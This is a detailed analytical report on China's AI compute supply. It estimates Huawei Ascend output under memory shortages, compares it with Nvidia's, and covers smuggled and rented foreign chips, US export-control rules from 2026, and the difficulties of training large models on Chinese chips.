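The next group is 910Cs with foreign memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. These took 7.6 million stacks, because about a fifth of chips fail in packaging. The remaining 2.8 million were enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Some of the 2025 chips had used smuggled memory instead, which left enough of the stockpile for 150,000 more, for a total of 430,000 in this group.

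The third group is 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM. CXMT's 30,000 wafers a month is its rate at the end of the year, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. These two delays reduce output for 2026 to about 90,000 wafers' worth, a quarter of a full year at that rate. Epoch AI assigns Huawei 75 percent of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's, or about 77,000 wafers. Each wafer of memory is therefore enough for only about three finished chips, while a wafer of logic dies is enough for 21 at the yields assumed earlier for SMIC.

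Finally, Epoch AI adds 80,000 950DTs made with newly smuggled HBM. It assumed that any unusual rise in revenue at two Samsung memory distributors, which analysts suspect of smuggling, came from selling HBM at $15 a gigabyte. Epoch AI calls this speculative. If the distributors charged more, the same revenue would represent less memory and fewer chips.

Epoch AI converts these units into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same rated speed. An Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100, and a 910C as nearly 0.8 of one.

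| Chip | Memory | Units | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Probably Chinese, not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent in computing power to 23 million H100s. That is about four times as many chips as Huawei, each with six to seven times the computing power, for roughly 26 times the total compute. Huawei's share is just under 4 percent, and would be only 6 percent at the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei.

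### Nearly 200 to 1

The stockpile of foreign HBM should be gone by the end of 2026. To see what Huawei could sustain without it, Epoch AI counts only the 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM, which equal about 120,000 H100s. Nvidia's total, equal to 23 million H100s, is nearly 200 times as large. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM, and its chips perform 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte. Multiplying those two figures gives almost the same ratio.

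The ratio of 200 to 1 leaves out the 750,000 950PRs, which probably also have Chinese memory. Including them raises Huawei's output to about 500,000 H100-equivalents and lowers the ratio to about 46 to 1. The 950PRs are poor at writing text, so this total overstates what they add to a training programme, but they do add something. The 200 to 1 ratio also depends on two timing allowances, one for the growth of CXMT's production and one for the five-month delay. Without them, four times as many 950DTs would count, and the ratio would be a little under 50 to 1. None of these ratios measures independence from foreign chipmaking tools, which both SMIC and CXMT use.

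### Forecasts to 2028 and 2030

Epoch AI expects Huawei, using only Chinese HBM, to produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, eight times as many as in 2026. Nvidia's output should approach 100 million, so its lead over Huawei would fall only from 200-fold to 100-fold. The reasons for the gap would change, however. Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold as CXMT adds wafers and improves its yields, but its advantage in arithmetic per gigabyte should grow from 2.7-fold to 9-fold as it moves to its Rubin Ultra chip.

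For this reason Epoch AI says the bottleneck begins to shift from memory to the performance of each chip. More memory would still let Huawei make more chips in 2028, under the model's assumption that HBM limits chip output throughout. But each additional gigabyte would add much less compute for Huawei than for Nvidia. Huawei could pair each gigabyte with more logic, but SMIC would then have to supply more dies.

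Huawei's plans for 2027, however, include a chip that makes sense only if the company expects to find more memory. In September 2026 it announced that this chip, the Ascend 960DT, would arrive in the first quarter of 2027 (AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026)), three quarters earlier than planned. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives its memory as 288 gigabytes, three times what Epoch AI assumes for a 950DT in 2026. If the 960DT performs twice as much arithmetic as the 950DT, as Huawei's roadmap implies, it will perform a third less per gigabyte of memory. The Information reports that the 960DT will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix HBM, and that Huawei has asked some customers to obtain the memory themselves.

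Smuggling HBM on a very large scale would help Huawei, but not enough to catch up with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese makers. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte, or about $300 billion at the Shenzhen broker's price, which works out at $110 or more a gigabyte.

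Epoch AI's calculation for 2030 is rougher. It assumes that China processes 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and uses 30 percent of them for HBM. That is 18 times the HBM wafer rate at the end of 2026. Huawei could then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in the year, still only 12 to 18 percent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028. The calculation relies on guesses about the Ascend 980 chip, for which Huawei has published no specifications.

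The forecasts have several weak points. The wafer figures for CXMT come from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published both Wang and colleagues and Patel and colleagues, so agreement between the two is not independent confirmation. Nvidia may fit Rubin Ultra with much less memory than it first planned, and Epoch AI's estimates of the chip's speed span a factor of two. Still, Epoch AI finds a gap of more than twentyfold through 2028 even at the extremes of its ranges, as long as Huawei has only Chinese HBM. That conclusion seems fairly safe, though the exact ratio seems uncertain.

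### Other designers want the same memory

Huawei also has to share CXMT's HBM with other Chinese chip designers. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are all increasing production of their own AI chips, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's portion of CXMT's HBM to fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028. Alibaba's cloud business is a major customer of CXMT and owns nearly 4 percent of it. Wang and colleagues think most Chinese designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it.

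The competition has raised prices. In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT, 20 to 50 percent more than two months before (Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026)). Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised their prices by similar amounts. Iluvatar doubled its planned shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips and gave ByteDance some chips that Iluvatar had reserved for its own use. Cambricon's sales fell short of expectations as supplies tightened, according to Popa (2026), in *CXMT to start AI memory production*.

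Adding the other Chinese designers does not change the comparison much. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei supplies 80 percent of Chinese AI compute. If that is right, all Chinese designers together will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, less than 5 percent of Nvidia's output. The American supply also includes AI chips designed by Google and Amazon.

### Why published estimates differ

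Published figures for China's AI chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips, people familiar with Huawei's plans said 300,000 to 400,000, and Patel and colleagues forecast 805,000 Ascends. The figures probably differ partly because Patel and colleagues count chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory as Chinese production. McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, says that SemiAnalysis expected only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips in 2025. Patel and colleagues forecast a number of that size for 2026, not 2025, and only if Huawei has no foreign memory.

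Patel and colleagues' 2026 forecast is far below Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips, but their estimates for Chinese HBM are close. Patel and colleagues expect it to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips, and Epoch AI expects 240,000. Epoch AI's total is higher because it also counts chips made with the remaining HBM stockpile, which lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected, and the 950PR, which uses slower memory. Patel and colleagues had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models and for serving them on a large scale. They were right about its drawbacks, but Huawei still found a use for it in the 950PR.

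McGuire assumed numbers of chips and multiplied them by their rated performance, without modeling memory. In his middle case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and its compute falls from just under 3 percent of Nvidia's to 1 percent. In his high case, Huawei makes twice as many chips, and the figure falls from 4 percent to 2 percent. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 lies between the two. Even if Epoch AI has underestimated CXMT, Huawei could double its output and still fall further behind Nvidia, because Nvidia's chips are improving so quickly.

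The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei planned to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, which matches Epoch AI's estimate. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, notes that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up.

### Counting bandwidth instead of arithmetic

All these ratios compare rated arithmetic speed, which understates Huawei's chips when memory speed limits performance. Nvidia has increased its chips' arithmetic speed faster than their memory bandwidth, so its lead in bandwidth is smaller. If Huawei has only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's lead in total bandwidth at 71 to 1 in 2026, compared with nearly 200 to 1 in arithmetic, and at 32 to 1 in 2028, compared with 100 to 1. If all 1.5 million Ascends of 2026 are counted at their rated memory speeds, the lead is about 18 to 1 in bandwidth, compared with 26 to 1 in arithmetic.

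The bandwidth figures are probably the better guide for serving users and for reinforcement learning. They are less relevant to pre-training, where the chip processes many tokens at once and arithmetic speed matters more. Even the most favourable bandwidth figure puts Huawei's output at about an eighteenth of Nvidia's.

Huawei's memory bandwidth also costs more than it seemed. The 950DT matches Nvidia's B300 in bandwidth per dollar only if it sells for $20,000, as Epoch AI assumed. Huawei was quoting $37,000 in September. At that price, and with the B300 still at $40,000, Nvidia's chip provides nearly twice as much bandwidth per dollar and about six times as much arithmetic per dollar.

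## Access to foreign chips

Chinese developers get most of their compute from American chips, which they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that they could use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Chinese-designed chips accounted for about 900,000 of these, and many were Ascends with dies from TSMC.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
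|---|---|---|
| Bought before October 2022 (mainly A100) | 63,000 | |
| Weakened models, 2022–23 (A800, H800) | 155,000 | |
| Weaker models, 2023–25 (H20, AMD's MI308X) | 245,000 | |
| All legal purchases | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented in foreign data centres | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Chinese-designed | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
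| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figures for legal sales are the most reliable because Nvidia and AMD publish their revenue. ChinaTalk estimated smuggling and renting by running many thousands of simulations, each drawing the unknowns at random from plausible ranges. A companion article started from the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The match is encouraging, but ChinaTalk says it is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude, which is hard to reconcile with the much narrower range it gives.

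### Chips bought legally

The controls of October 2022 covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips. By then Chinese companies had bought roughly 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s, which they kept. Nvidia slowed the connections on two models and sold them in China as the A800 and H800, about 120,000 of each in a year. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, ended those sales by tightening the limit on arithmetic speed. Nvidia's next model for China, the H20, had about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but unusually fast memory. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US government began requiring a licence for them in April 2025.

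The older chips could still train a large model. A run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's could be finished within three months on 10,000 H800s, and China bought nearly twelve times that many. But many companies share these chips, and they also need them for experiments and for serving customers.

The table understates how useful the H20s are. All 1.5 million count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because that measure ignores memory speed. According to ChinaTalk, an H20 is arguably better than an H100 at generating text. The H20s may therefore be several times as useful for serving users and for reinforcement learning as all the other chips China bought legally.

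### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has probably brought China about as much computing power as legal purchases, and perhaps more. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled total through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is close to the computing power that xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. The first estimate began with indictments and press investigations, which together allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that. In one, the US Justice Department has accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, though prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth to China in the indictment. In the other, reporters found that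 Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at its sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of these accusations.

Epoch AI discounted the cases for possible error and then assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate influenced by evidence on tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave an estimate of 530,000. The other estimate multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might handle, and gave 700,000. The true detection rate is unknown, and Epoch AI's range of 10 to 80 percent is wide enough to change the first estimate severalfold.

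ChinaTalk's lower figure, 452,000, relies partly on an estimate by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk counted each of them as an H100. But by Epoch AI's reading, CNAS assumed that about a third were A100s, which have less than a third of an H100's speed, so the 2024 figure should be closer to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s. ChinaTalk's estimate for 2025 is probably too low, because it assumed a larger share of H100s than Epoch AI did and fewer of Nvidia's newer and much faster Blackwell chips. That estimate also rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case came out, so it depends partly on how much smuggling prosecutors have found.

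Trade statistics provide a check on smuggling estimates that does not rely on prosecutions. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference bought as much compute per dollar as the servers in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents through Malaysia alone. This suggests that Epoch AI's lower bound of 290,000 is conservative, though some of the discrepancy may have an innocent explanation.

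Epoch AI estimates that the computing power smuggled each year tripled between 2024 and 2025, from about 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. The number of chips rose by about two-thirds, and the rest of the increase came from the switch to more powerful Blackwells. The licence requirement for the H20 gave buyers a new reason to turn to smugglers. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion in sales of smuggled chips in roughly the three months after the requirement took effect. Recent prosecutions may have reduced smuggling. Smuggled chips are harder to use in large clusters because Nvidia will not service them, and it is unclear how well other engineers can repair them.

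Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute depend on what they count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, less than the share of any one of the largest American cloud companies. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and finds that about 10 percent of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72 percent in the United States. Customs records may include some smuggled chips, because selling them is legal inside China and importers have little reason to hide them from Chinese officials.

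### Rented chips

A company that cannot import a chip can still use one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A data centre in Malaysia could therefore import Nvidia's best chips and legally rent them to a Chinese customer that Nvidia could not sell them to.

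The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judges that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States as well, but Carnegie thinks they prefer other countries, where Washington has less power to collect intelligence on them. TechSpot, citing a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, says Chinese companies have steadily shifted to data centres in places such as Singapore and Malaysia since the H20 restrictions of April 2025.

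How much compute Chinese companies rent is the least certain number in the table. ChinaTalk added up known and reported projects, then allowed for unreported ones. The biggest unknown is a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is a ceiling because it counts all the compute that cloud companies had available to rent to anyone. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if press reports are accurate.

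ChinaTalk doubted that Chinese companies could use chips rented abroad for large training runs because of latency, the delay in sending signals over long distances. This seems mistaken. During training, the chips exchange data mostly with one another inside one data centre, so a delay of a fraction of a second between that data centre and Beijing hardly matters. A reader suggested a more plausible obstacle, that Chinese rules restrict sending users' data abroad.

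The supply of rented chips was also growing quickly. *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a projection from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the supply would rise from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. The increase would have been twice Huawei's output for 2026.

### The H200 and Beijing's refusal

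In January 2026 Washington reopened a legal channel. BIS had presumed that it would deny any licence to export an advanced AI chip to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it now considers applications case by case if a chip passes two tests. Its memory bandwidth must be below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and its "total processing performance" (TPP) must be below 21,000. TPP combines speed and precision:

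TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H200, like the H100, performs about 2,000 trillion operations a second on eight-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 16,000. Its TPP and its memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second are both under the limits. The B300 performs 13,500 trillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, so its TPP is 54,000, far over the limit.

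The exporter must also certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and that total shipments of the chip model to China will not exceed half of what American customers have received. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely. King reports that licences allow each customer at most 75,000 chips.

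Even 75,000 H200s would be a large cluster, but Beijing has discouraged companies from buying them. It had already restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own restrictions on it in July 2025. According to Kok and colleagues, Nvidia has confirmed that it stopped shipping H200s to China even though it held some American licences. They also cite a Reuters report of 5 November that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. Those chips would equal about 600,000 H100s, more than all the foreign compute that China had bought legally by the end of 2025 and about two-thirds of Huawei's output for 2026. On this evidence, the Chinese government is keeping a good deal of compute from its own developers.

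Another gap concerned the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever it receives them. But in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a wider set of controls from the last days of the Biden administration, which left some doubt about what still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports concern that Chinese companies had used this uncertainty to obtain Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement had remained in force throughout.

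Nobody has published a count of the chips subsidiaries received that year. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that the guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. The guidance also left Chinese companies free to rent from data centres that other companies owned.

### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Washington restricted renting six months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to export advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows the data centre will supply Chinese companies with a significant amount of compute. The data centre's owner also needs a licence if it takes on such customers later. According to the Carnegie Endowment, BIS already had the power to attach such conditions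 to chip exports but had not used it.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is equivalent to 750 H100s, at 16,000 each, or only about 220 B300s. A company could run experiments or train a small model on 750 H100s, but at the utilisation Denain and Wu assume, a run the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's would take from fourteen months to nearly three years.

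Under the rule, BIS will consider licence applications case by case, and data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to linked data centres that operate as one, so a Chinese company might still rent small amounts of computing power at many separate sites. That could help it serve customers, but a large pre-training run needs its chips close together. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that a user sees. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has an obvious use for that exemption, and BIS may find it hard to verify what companies use rented chips for.

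BIS also began to require licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. But the rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it appears not to cover chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, might cover those chips. The House of Representatives passed it on 14 January 2026, and Asia Times reports that it would expand the government's authority over foreign adversaries' use of cloud computing.

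The rule disrupted business almost at once. Kok and colleagues report that bankers paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that was to serve ByteDance, and that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that reduced access could make a future model take longer to develop, and said, "It sets everyone back in China." Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its data-centre plans. These statements are stronger evidence than most of what is available on renting, because named executives made them to investors and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the damage.

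If BIS refuses most licences and data centres comply, China will lose more compute than Huawei makes in a year, by ChinaTalk's count. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that overseas data centres provide about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI compute, and ChinaTalk's figures imply 36 percent.

### Moonshot's supply

When Moonshot released Kimi K3, American rules did not yet limit how much compute a Chinese company could rent abroad. Several later reports describe how much Moonshot relies on rented chips, but they all either rely on unnamed sources or lack public confirmation.

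In early November, before the new rule, Moonshot was reportedly seeking access to Nvidia chips through European neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out AI chips (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). That search may now be futile, because the rule applies to data centres in every foreign country. Two people told The Information that Moonshot had also dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia in the week that BIS announced the rule (*China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*).

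A rough calculation shows how much computing power Moonshot may have lost. At the end of October a B300 cost $7.72 an hour to rent, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,200 B300s for a year, equivalent to about 5,500 H100s. Their combined TPP would be about ten times the new threshold. Training another model of Kimi K3's size on as many tokens as DeepSeek used would take about 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The Indonesian chips could finish that run in four to ten months, while only 750 H100s would take two and a half to six years. The contract may have had a lower hourly price or a different length, so these figures indicate only the scale.

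Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects that interval to stretch to a year or longer if it loses all overseas compute, according to people familiar with the company cited in a Reuters report carried by The Business Times. If the interval depended only on compute, a doubling would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its compute abroad. The actual share could be higher or lower, because each model tends to need more compute than the last and Moonshot keeps finding ways to train more efficiently. Moonshot's forecast is also for a total loss of access, which licences or smaller rentals might prevent. One source in the same report said the rule could delay Z.ai's next flagship model, already late for other reasons, into 2027.

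Moonshot can also rent chips inside China, but mostly from its rivals. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best in a shortage because they invested early in their own data centres. He considers start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable. The rule could therefore change which Chinese companies lead as well as how fast they advance.

### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

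Americans who favour selling chips to China argue that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was long one of the most vocal advocates of such sales in Washington. A developer who can buy from Nvidia has little reason to put up with Chinese chips, whose software Blablová and Rahman describe as bug-prone and poorly documented. Without demanding customers, that software would improve slowly, and Huawei would have less money to develop better chips. On this view, export controls give Huawei a protected market. Kok and colleagues report that the November rule has turned Chinese chips from a back-up plan into a priority for Chinese companies.

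Opponents reply that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply. The Institute for Progress makes this argument about the B30A, a Blackwell chip proposed for China. It argues that controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many chips Huawei can produce, and that Beijing would guarantee demand for Chinese chips whatever Nvidia sold. If Huawei sells every chip it can make, imported chips add to China's compute without taking sales from Huawei.

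McGuire calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The Institute for Progress says Huawei does not plan to have a chip that matches the H200 before the end of 2027. It argues that Chinese developers could use H200s to build supercomputers with performance similar to the best American ones, at roughly 50 percent greater cost.

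For the next few years, opponents of selling chips to China have the stronger argument, because Huawei's output is limited by a shortage of memory, not customers. Ho says that SMIC is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek must wait more than a year for the latest chips. The case for selling would be stronger if Chinese factories had spare chips and needed buyers, which may happen in the 2030s.

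Beijing held back 600,000 H200s while its developers were short of compute, which showed that it takes the danger of dependence seriously and will make large sacrifices to avoid it. This supports one part of the case for selling chips to China, but it also weakens the policy, since Washington cannot make China dependent on chips that Beijing refuses to let in.

Washington can cut off Chinese companies more easily when they rent American chips abroad than when they buy them. An H200 in Shanghai will keep working whatever BIS decides, but the operator of a data centre in Malaysia can close a customer's account. Cutting companies off would weaken the threat in future, because they would be slower to rely on foreign data centres again. However, they cannot replace American chips quickly. Nvidia still had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Wang, who expects Chinese chipmakers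 to have "a huge gap to fill" if Nvidia stops supplying the H20 and H200 altogether.

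## Training on Chinese chips

Without Nvidia's chips, Chinese developers would have to train on Huawei's Ascend chips or similar ones. They already use such chips to run models for users. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together on one model.

A company that serves users runs many separate copies of its model, so a chip failure stops only one copy. In training, however, each chip processes its own share of the text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips must then combine their results before starting the next step, so one slow chip delays the whole cluster and one failed chip can stop it.

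Chip failures are frequent in large clusters. If each chip failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have a failure about every 53 minutes. Developers therefore save the state of the model at intervals. After a failure, they load the last saved copy and repeat the work done since.

Training also needs more dependable arithmetic, because a rounding error goes into the parameters and affects every later step. When a model is answering a user, the same error may spoil only that answer. Developers still like to train with eight-bit numbers, because they need half the memory of sixteen-bit ones and chips usually process them twice as fast. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) point out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that DeepSeek trains in an eight-bit format that Huawei's 950 chip supports but its 910C does not.

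### Utilisation and run time

Utilisation, the share of rated speed that a run achieves, falls when chips wait for data or for one another. The length of a run is

run time = C / (n × s × U)

where C is the number of operations, n the number of chips, s the rated speed of each and U the utilisation. Suppose a developer wants to perform 10^26 operations, about ten times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro needed. It has 50,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations a second, which is the Ascend 950's speed on eight-bit numbers. At 30 percent utilisation:

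10^26 / (50,000 × 10^15 × 0.30) ≈ 6.7 million seconds ≈ 77 days

At 15 percent, the same run takes 154 days. Failures and restarts add more time. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume that training on one large Chinese cluster progressed 40 to 75 percent of the time, which would lengthen the 77-day run to between 103 and 193 days.

Two teams have published utilisation figures for very large models on Ascend chips. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025), Huawei's report on its model, describes an increase from 18.9 to 30.0 percent. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports an increase from 11.67 percent with openly available software to 34.22 percent. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35 percent for Nvidia's H800, so a well-tuned Ascend cluster seems to waste about as much of its rated speed as an ordinary Nvidia one. But both teams had reason to want a high figure and did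 a great deal of engineering to reach it. A developer who used the openly available software as it comes might get a third of the speed.

### Linking many weak chips

Huawei tries to make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack, and each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but only 100 outside the rack. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical cables to link 384 chips across 16 racks, and each can send 400 gigabytes a second to any other. Epoch AI thinks Huawei is arguably most competitive in these large systems.

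The next system, due at the end of 2026, links 8,192 chips, and Huawei plans one with 15,488 for late 2027. At 8,192 chips, Huawei can no longer give every pair a full-speed connection. It puts 64 chips in a rack, joins 16 racks into a pod of 1,024 and connects eight pods through another layer of switches. The advertised rate, 1,000 gigabytes a second, is what each chip can send into the network. Data for a distant chip may pass through several shared links and be delayed by other traffic. Huawei has not published measurements of this slowdown. Adding switches and optical parts also increases power use and the number of breakdowns.

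Mixture-of-experts models suit this design fairly well, because a developer can spread the "experts" over many chips and the messages between them are small. When the Shenzhen team profiled DeepSeek-V4-Pro on linked Ascends, communication took 52.2 percent of the chips' working time, but traffic between experts accounted for only 7.6 percentage points of that. Combining results across chips took 25.2 points, and passing work from one group of layers to the next took 19.2. The fast links had dealt with the traffic between experts, which they were built to handle, and the team had to reduce the remaining delays by rearranging the work.

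Some delays slow training more on larger clusters, so a small test can understate them. China Telecom, a state-owned phone company that also develops models, found that its Ascend chips sometimes sat idle because background programs were occupying the CPUs that send them work. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the company's report, says that separating these programs from the training work raised training speed by 1 to 2 percent on 512 chips and by 5 to 10 percent on 8,192.

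### CANN and CUDA

Developers program Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a collection of software that includes fast routines, called kernels, for the operations models use most. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, and Epoch AI judges it to be years behind. Nvidia's advantage comes largely from its customers, because leading AI companies push its chips to the limit and find the slow routines, which Nvidia then fixes. A developer who leaves CUDA has to redo much of this work, from individual kernels to the stability of the whole cluster (云鹏, *国芯训国模，真交卷了*, 2026).

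The Shenzhen team found that Huawei's kernels for matrix multiplication, the most common operation in any model, kept the chip's matrix unit more than 90 percent busy. The kernels for DeepSeek's sparse attention, a new method that computes attention over only part of a long text, kept the arithmetic circuits they use only about 10 percent busy and took roughly a quarter of all computing time. Sparse attention reads from scattered locations in memory, which would be hard to do efficiently on many chips, so CANN only partly explains the low utilization. But frontier developers keep inventing such methods, and on Ascend chips they have to write more of the optimized code themselves.

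AI can now do some of the work of writing kernels. The Shenzhen team used an AI agent to search for faster versions of the slowest ones, which contributed to the team's threefold gain. Epoch AI also thinks CANN could improve quickly if Chinese developers became customers as demanding as Nvidia's. They are short of compute and publish their designs, so they have good reasons to help Huawei find its bottlenecks. But they still use Nvidia's chips when they can get them.

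### Three meanings of "trained on Chinese chips"

Press reports often fail to distinguish three uses of Chinese chips. A model "runs on" Chinese chips if they serve it to users, whatever chips trained it. It is "fine-tuned on" them if someone used them to train a finished model further. It is "pre-trained on" them if they were used for the first and most expensive stage of training, which starts from random parameters. Only pre-training on Chinese chips shows that a developer could have made the model without foreign ones.

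*Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash as evidence that domestic chips are increasingly used for training. But Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, said only that the model had run on 100,000 such chips in a trial before its release, processing 62 trillion tokens. That shows the chips can serve a model at impressive scale, but it isn't evidence that they were used for training. The common phrase "Day 0 adaptation" means only that a new model works on a chip from the day the model is released. More than ten Chinese chipmakers achieved this for one SenseTime model in November 2026.

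The main attempts at training large language models on Chinese chips are these:

| Model | Date | Parameters (active) | Chinese chips | Work done on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | May 2025 | 718 billion (39 billion) | About 6,000 Ascends | All training |
| DeepSeek's R2 | 2025 | Unknown | Unknown number of Ascends | Training run, abandoned |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, adapted in Shenzhen | June 2026 | 1.6 trillion (49 billion) | At least 1,000 Ascend 910Cs | Further training of a finished model |
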